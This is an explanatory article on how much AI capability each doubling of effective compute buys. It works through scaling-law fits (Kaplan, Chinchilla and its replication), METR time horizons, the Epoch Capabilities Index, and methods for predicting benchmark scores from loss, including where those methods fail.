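# How much AI capability a doubling of effective compute buys, and how errors in that figure affect forecasts

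## What is effective compute, and what does capability per doubling mean?

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Forecasters who use this measure first project how fast it will grow. To turn that projection into a forecast of what future systems will be able to do, they also need an estimate of how much capability each doubling of effective compute adds.

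### Counting compute in doublings

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers stored inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of data. A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, used in this process. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in May 2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (March 2023).

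That is a 67-fold increase. Forecasters usually take the logarithm of such a multiple and report that training compute doubled about six times, or rose by 1.8 orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a tenfold change and equals about 3.32 doublings.) They do this partly for convenience, because compute has grown exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line, and factors that multiply become terms that add. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year is equivalent to 2.0 to 2.3 doublings a year. Forecasters also make a working assumption that a doubling from a small base and a doubling from a large one add similar amounts of capability, even if the second takes a hundred times as much compute. Without something like that assumption, there would be no single figure for capability per doubling.

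### Better methods as extra compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability, measured against a stated baseline. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. It summarises a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the methods of 2019 could match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, with 44 times less compute. For that task, algorithmic efficiency in 2019 was therefore 44 relative to 2012.

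The idea of effective compute entered AI forecasting in stages. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of 2020. The hypotheses Cotra weighted most heavily had medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Later improvements in methods reduce the compute required, and according to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years. Because Cotra had only one target, the forecast didn't need a scale for capabilities below it.

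Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as software times physical compute. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with 2020 software. Because software and physical compute are multiplied, their growth rates add. Davidson guessed that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to perform 20% of them, with anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. This estimate gives the compute needed for a capability gain, and it can be inverted to give the gain per doubling. Four orders of magnitude is 13.3 doublings, so a gain of 80 percentage points works out to about 6 points per doubling, with a plausible range of 3 to 24.

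Ho and colleagues then estimated the software term for language models from data. They collected 231 models with published test results and fitted an equation in which the passage of time acts like an increase in parameters and training data. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating this rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. That is 14.4 doublings from algorithms and 19.9 from physical compute, or 34.4 in total after rounding. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows an algorithmic gain as large as 22,000-fold.

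*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, reports a comparison showing that the Cotra and Davidson forecasts underestimated growth in effective compute. The forecasts had it growing 3.6-fold a year (1.8 doublings), but later data put the figure at 10.7-fold (3.4 doublings). Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year rather than the expected 1.3-fold. The essay then describes AI as getting 10.7 times "better" each year, which treats effective compute as capability. Converting one to the other requires an estimate of how much capability each doubling adds.

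### Four measures of capability

A conversion factor has no meaning until someone names the measure of capability, and four are in common use.

**Loss** is the measure closest to the training process. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is an average penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual next token falls. Ho and colleagues start from a standard formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and together they make up the reducible loss. On this measure, a gain in capability is a fall in loss, and a natural conversion factor is the percentage of reducible loss that one doubling removes. Loss changes smoothly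 and researchers can measure it on small, cheap models, but it is remote from anything a user would notice.

**Benchmark scores** are closer to practical use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. Scores have a ceiling near 100% and often a floor (25% for guessing among four options), so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. On a logistic curve, the usual choice for this shape, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 60% raises a score of 95% only to 96.6%. A figure in points per doubling therefore applies only near the score where it was measured.

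**The time horizon** avoids the ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that range from picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them; a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates. Then they ran each AI about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

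probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. Each AI has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If we take five as typical, the curve implies that an AI succeeds about 12% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

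METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an AI can work unattended, and that AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. A January 2026 update by METR, with 228 tasks, left the long-run doubling time at seven months but put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

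Individual horizons are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and since May 2026 it has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. A conversion factor depends on ratios between models, which are somewhat more reliable because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon. A harder problem is that equal ratios may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty for AIs barely rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold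 gains, and a conversion factor measured across the easier range is likely to be too high for the rest.

**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** dispenses with human time and infers difficulty from the AI results themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

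Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models need not have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them, so the index can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single benchmark to measure both. The units are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, only differences in ECI carry information. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

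### From growth in inputs to growth in capability

Suppose that capability depends on effective compute and on nothing else. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this assumption for the time horizon, writing it as Y = F(A × C), with Y the horizon, A algorithmic efficiency and C training compute. They leave the shape of F open, requiring only that it be smooth. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives a relation that most compute-based forecasts use in some form:

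**capability growth = conversion factor × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)**

Both terms in the bracket are in doublings per year. For the time horizon, the left side is also in doublings per year, so the conversion factor is a pure number called the horizon elasticity, the number of doublings of horizon per doubling of compute. For the ECI, the left side would be in points per year and the factor in points per doubling. The two inputs share a single factor because F is assumed to depend only on their product. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that algorithmic gains vary with the scale of compute, which calls this assumption into question.

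The relation holds at any moment, whatever the shape of F. A forecaster who uses one number for the factor across many years also assumes that the horizon is a power of effective compute, so that each doubling multiplies the horizon by the same amount.

Whitfill and colleagues give a full set of values for the time horizon. They estimate the elasticity at 0.454 from models of different sizes in two openly available families. All the values below come from this 2025 study and serve as the running example.

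| Quantity | Doublings per year | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.83 | 3.5 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 3.78 | 13.7 |
| Time horizon (0.454 × the sum, before rounding) | 1.71 | 3.3 |

A rate of 1.71 doublings a year is one doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. An elasticity of 0.454 means that one doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. At that elasticity, the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute in the Astral Codex Ten comparison would lengthen the horizon only 2.9-fold.

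The agreement with METR's trend doesn't test the numbers, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the rate of algorithmic progress from that trend, the elasticity and the growth of compute. (The compute figure in the table is implied by the other values.) The algorithmic rate is therefore a residual estimate, which includes any errors in those inputs. Its 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 5.2 doublings a year.

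If compute and algorithms both keep their past pace, a forecaster can extrapolate the horizon trend directly, without the conversion factor. The factor matters when an input changes pace. If compute growth halves to 0.975 doublings a year and algorithms keep improving as before, effective compute grows by about 2.8 doublings a year and the horizon by 1.27, so the horizon's doubling time lengthens from seven months to 9.4. Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger slowdown, because in their model algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. If compute for experiments slows in step with compute for training, the growth rates of compute and algorithms both eventually halve, and the doubling time rises to 14 months. The factor also applies to a single jump in compute. A developer that trains a model with ten times the compute of its last, using the same methods, should expect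 a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

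## How much does a doubling of compute lower the training loss?

Researchers have trained hundreds of small models with different amounts of compute, recorded the loss each one reached, and found simple formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to compute. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), frontier developers use these laws when designing models and deciding how to divide up their compute.

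Pretraining loss is the average penalty per token, where the penalty is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 nats if p was 50% and 2.3 nats if p was 10%. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 14%. Part of the loss, E, is irreducible for any model because many different words could follow a phrase like "She opened the".

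### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that when model size suits the compute budget, loss is proportional to C^−0.050, where C is training compute. Doubling compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a 3.4% reduction. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

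Kaplan and colleagues fitted this law without an irreducible loss term. They knew that the trend had to level off, but they saw no sign of it in their data. They also noticed that their equations would eventually conflict. Their recipe put most new compute into larger models and little into more data, so at some point the predicted loss would be lower than the data could support. They put that point at a loss of 1.7 nats and roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 used over twenty times that much compute. Once data became the limit, their equations implied an exponent of only 0.03, which means each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 2.1%.

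Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later built on:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the entropy of natural text, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having only N parameters and only D training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it.

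To get from this formula to a return on compute, suppose that a developer has a budget C = 6ND and wants the lowest possible loss. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by an amount proportional to αA/N^α, and raising D by 1% lowers it by an amount proportional to βB/D^β. Each uses the same extra compute, so at the best split the two gains are equal:

**αA/N^α = βB/D^β**

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting those back into the loss formula, both reducible terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

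**L − E = K × C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)**

K is a constant. With the published exponents, γ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154, and 2^−0.154 is 0.90. Each doubling of compute therefore removes about 10% of the reducible loss.

### The replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) doubted the published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original paper's figures, then repeated the fit. They found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants give γ = 0.178, so each doubling of compute removes 11.6% of the reducible loss.

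Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original fit. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. This hardly affects the return on compute, since the unrounded exponents give 10.2% per doubling instead of 10.1%. Second, the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The early stop explains the original paper's very narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The replication's constants imply about 20, which makes them the better choice for forecasting.

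Later fits give similar returns. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula to results on another web dataset, setting α and β equal, and got 0.353 for both, or 11.5% per doubling. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained new models on a modern dataset and found α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which combine to γ = 0.171, or 11.2% per doubling. The combined figure varies less than the exponents because a lower α and a higher β partly cancel.

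### Ten doublings, worked through

The table starts from 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and applies both sets of constants (the original ones unrounded). Losses are in nats and assume the split between parameters and data that minimizes loss under each set of constants.

| Doublings | Compute (FLOP) | Original: total loss | Original: reducible | Replication: total loss | Replication: reducible |
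|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.918 | 0.225 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.895 | 0.202 | 1.956 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.825 | 0.132 | 1.902 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.770 | 0.077 | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Under the replication's constants, each doubling of compute removes 11.6% of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain shrinks from 0.018 nats for the first doubling to 0.006 for the tenth. A thousand-fold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 6%.

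Most of the gap between Chinchilla's 10% and Kaplan's 3.4% arises because the first is a percentage of reducible loss and the second is a percentage of total loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a scale that Kaplan's experiments covered, reducible loss is about a third of the total, and both sets of Chinchilla constants imply that a doubling lowers total loss by about 3.4%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams used different data and counted parameters differently. At Gopher's budget, a doubling lowers total loss by only about 1%, so a forecaster who extended Kaplan's 3.4% to that scale would overstate the fall about threefold.

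Whether the proportional or the absolute gain matters more depends on how much a lower loss improves the model. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, in which case even a small step close to the floor could greatly improve quality. This can't be settled from loss alone, because average loss can fall smoothly while scores on individual tasks rise, stall or drop, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

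### Where is the floor?

The accuracy of any percentage of reducible loss depends on the estimate of E, the irreducible loss. At Gopher's compute budget, reducible loss is 12% of total loss under the original constants and 8% under the replication's. A doubling removes a larger percentage of reducible loss under the replication's constants, but the first doubling from that budget removes less loss in absolute terms (0.018 nats against 0.023) because the replication's higher E leaves less to remove.

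The fitted exponent also depends on the floor, and a lower floor gives a lower exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor (the irreducible term) can understate scaling exponents by more than a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows the effect in models trained with up to about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The best-fitting compute exponent is 0.048 with a floor near zero and 0.074 with a floor of 1.05. Both curves give a loss of about 2.5 for the largest models, but after ten more doublings of compute the first gives about 1.8 and the second about 1.9. A formula with two power-law terms, a floor of 0.11 and a long-run exponent of 0.03 fits the data better than either curve and gives about 2.0.

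Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this ambiguity for the Chinchilla formula. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst, which is 4 to 7 doublings. Some of that spread arises because the usual fitting method often misses the best fit, and a more thorough search would remove that part. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

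Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line relating compute to the lowest achievable loss curved slightly in their own data, so small and large models gave different projections. They left the matter to future work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap between the fitted runs and the target run widens.

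Several groups have therefore tried to improve the formula. One common change, which Mlodozeniec and Frei list among the alternatives, raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a further power. That power multiplies γ, so it also affects the return on compute. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. On one large set of runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to bigger models to about a third of Chinchilla's, though on the farthest extrapolations the two errors were nearly equal (2.32 against 2.46). Barkeshli and colleagues would replace the two-variable formula with a small neural network. They use the network to predict losses, then fit the curve L = E + K × C^−γ to the best loss at each compute budget.

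Estimates of how much further the loss of current models can fall range from a little to not at all. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to a loss floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in its comparison, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which leaves about 7% of its loss reducible. As a check, the paper also tries a floor equal to Kimi's loss, which would leave none of it reducible.

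### When parameters and data fall out of balance

The 10 to 12% return assumes that developers split compute optimally between parameters and data. Gopher's split was poor, with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Under the replication's constants, an optimally split model could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute, so the poor split wasted one doubling. Under the original constants, a third of the compute would have been enough.

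Some developers now deliberately use more data per parameter than minimizes training loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. With Gopher's training compute and 200 tokens per parameter, the replication's constants imply that a model reaches the same loss as a balanced model trained with 1.6 times less compute, which is equivalent to losing about 0.7 doublings. If developers keep to that ratio, this loss of effective compute happens only once, and later doublings lower the training loss by nearly the normal amount. But a forecaster who compares a balanced model with an overtrained successor will underestimate how much a doubling lowers the loss. The best ratio itself barely changes because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal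 Scaling* (2025) shows, it varies with compute only to the extent that α and β differ.

Kaplan's recipe increased parameters as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, so the ratio of parameters to data moved further from the optimum as compute grew. Under the replication's constants, the data term would eventually dominate the reducible loss, and each doubling of compute would then remove less than 7% of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates how much compute a developer saves at each budget by switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's. Forecasters would count this saving as algorithmic efficiency.

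In the extreme case, a developer has run out of new text and can only enlarge the model. Suppose it starts from the best split between parameters and data at Gopher's budget, under the replication's constants. The first doubling spent entirely on parameters still removes 11% of the reducible loss, but the tenth removes only 2.3%. Together, the ten doublings lower the loss as much as five balanced doublings would.

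Repeating the data postpones this problem. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the main 2023 result: up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at around 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that in the formula behind this result, the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially, which limits the effective amount of data. In practice, too many passes can even raise the loss, as happened when *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens.

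Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling also depends on model size. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text and estimated how much new text each repeated or paraphrased token was worth. At 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition helps at most as much as adding new text about four times the size of the original dataset. The ceiling falls as models grow and as the supply of new tokens per parameter rises. Extrapolating from these small models, they conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models near 3 billion parameters trained at roughly Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, that larger models should repeat their data fewer times, and that paraphrasing does not help models of 7 billion parameters or more.

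## How does a lower loss turn into higher benchmark scores?

Doubling compute at Gopher's budget lowers training loss by about 0.02 nats, but forecasters cannot convert that reduction directly into a benchmark score. To predict a score, they usually combine two fitted curves, one that predicts a loss from compute and one that predicts benchmark accuracy from that loss.

### The two-step method

The loss in the middle is usually a task loss, which researchers measure on the benchmark itself. They show the model a question followed by the correct answer, add up the penalties on the answer's tokens and divide by the answer's length. Even a model that gets every question wrong has a task loss, and this loss tends to fall smoothly with compute, so small, cheap models can supply the data for the first curve. For the second curve, most teams use a sigmoid:

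**accuracy = b + a × σ(k × (L₀ − L))**

Here L is the task loss, σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time-horizon fit, b is the score from guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. The curve is steepest where the loss equals L₀, and k sets how steep it is.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to forecast the performance of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and fitted a trend from compute to task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 12 doublings beyond the largest small run, and the forecast was only slightly below the model's actual score. The second curve, from loss to score, required less extrapolation because Meta also fitted it to larger models from its previous generation, Llama 2. Meta showed this result only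 for ARC Challenge.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, combining four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) with four amounts of data (1 to 10 times the Chinchilla ratio). For the first step, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to task loss instead of pretraining loss. For the second, they used about 1,400 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), because models of every size and stage fell close to one sigmoid. They then predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two target models.

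The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the larger one. On four of the eight benchmarks, the error was under 2 points for both models. The table gives relative errors for the smaller model.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy, given the true task loss | Error in accuracy, both steps chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
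| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

The errors in the two steps compounded on ARC Challenge and partly cancelled on PIQA and Social IQa. On OpenBookQA the error came mainly from the second step, and on ARC Easy mainly from the first. Benchmarks with large errors tended to be those where a small model's task loss fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, which gives forecasters some warning.

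The choice of loss matters too. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on general web text, the error in predicting the smaller model's ARC Challenge score fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the error in predicting the larger model's MMLU score rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. They could tell which loss worked better for each benchmark only because the large models had already been trained.

### Why points per doubling is not one number

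Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds of success. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so they are zero at 50% and positive above it. Each doubling then multiplies the odds by 1.6.

| Score before | Score after one doubling | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 28.6% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 61.5% | 11.5 |
| 80% | 86.5% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 96.8% | 1.8 |

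The conversion factor is the same in every row when measured in log-odds, but it varies more than sixfold in percentage points. A forecaster who measured a gain of 11.5 points per doubling at a score of 50% and extrapolated in a straight line would predict 96% after four doublings, but the curve gives 87%. Starting from 5%, the same line would greatly overestimate the gains at first. On a test with four options, guessing alone scores about 25%, so the steepest doubling adds 8.7 points instead of 11.5.

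The gain also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test because half the questions are easy for it (log-odds of 2, or 88%) and half are hard (−2, or 12%). Adding 0.47 to the log-odds of every question raises the total by only 5 points, less than half the gain on a test where the model has a 50% chance on every question. Scores therefore rise more gradually, and over a wider range of model ability, on a benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty than on one with uniform questions.

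Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) build this into their forecasts in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They give each model an ability and each question a difficulty, much as the ECI does for whole benchmarks, and they found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their data covered 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. After calibrating the questions, they could estimate a new model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. Ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the curve for the harder ARC Challenge.

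Truong and colleagues then used the method to predict which of 20 training datasets would give a 1-billion-parameter model the best score. It matched the best version of the two-step method on three benchmarks and beat it on four. They found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to the questions being too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models. The straight-line trend in ability is the most convenient result here for forecasters because it would give them a constant factor per doubling, but results from models of at most 1 billion parameters are weak evidence that the trend continues at the frontier.

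For larger models, the gain has been measured directly in benchmark points. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models in Epoch AI's benchmark data. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.6 points per doubling. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did no better than chance, so the gain per doubling was close to zero. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, or 5.1 per doubling, with much more scatter. On both benchmarks, recent models outscored older ones that had used the same compute, so neither slope isolates the effect of compute.

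### Skipping the loss

If errors in the two steps can compound, one remedy is to drop the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with a power law:

**−ln Q = A / C^α**

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. A and α are constants for each benchmark. Each doubling of compute shrinks −ln Q by the same percentage. The curve is S-shaped, like a sigmoid, but it is steepest at a score of 37% instead of 50% and approaches 100% more slowly.

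The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. They fitted the power law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with 20 training tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over all 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a direct comparison, the power law's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

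Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error above 30 points when they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step. The two experiments differ enough to explain much of the gap. Krajewski and colleagues used a different formula, fitted it to many more runs, left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, and extrapolated over 2.7 doublings, compared with six to eight for the ladder. Their result is good evidence for the direct law over short extrapolations, but it doesn't show that the law would beat the two-step method over the 12 doublings that Meta attempted. OpenAI did try a direct fit over a long range. Krajewski and colleagues note that it used a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate to forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute.

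The choice of formula makes little difference at first but a large difference later. The table below compares three laws for a model that starts with a score of 5%, all set so that the next doubling raises the score to 7.8%. The first law adds 0.47 to the log-odds at every doubling. Under the two-step law, log-odds rise in proportion to the fall in task loss, and each doubling is assumed to remove 11.6% of the reducible task loss, the figure from the Chinchilla replication. The last column shows the direct power law.

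| Doublings | Constant gain in log-odds | Two-step law with a loss floor | Direct power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 36% | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 85% | 48% | 54% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Under the two-step law, the gain in log-odds falls from 0.47 for the first doubling to 0.14 for the eleventh as the reducible loss shrinks. The score cannot pass 75%, because the loss cannot fall below its floor. Real fits often force the curve through 100% at zero loss, as Bhagia and colleagues did, but a model whose loss has a floor above zero cannot reach that point. A forecaster with data from only the first doubling or two could not tell the three laws apart.

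A much larger set of models supports a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, at least within the range of the data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted a sigmoid to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The sigmoid's average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, and a more flexible curve did no better than the sigmoid. But they tested only compute levels present in both periods, so the result doesn't show which law a forecaster should extend by ten doublings.

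### How often the mapping breaks down

The evidence so far comes mostly from benchmarks where scores improve predictably as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common this is, using results for 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024. Accuracy closely followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores worsened as loss fell, rose and then fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

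The 39% figure understates the share of tasks that a sigmoid can fit. Lourie and colleagues counted flat-then-steep curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but a sigmoid can fit such a curve once the data cover its steep part. The tasks on which better models scored worse are a more serious problem, since no rising curve fits them.

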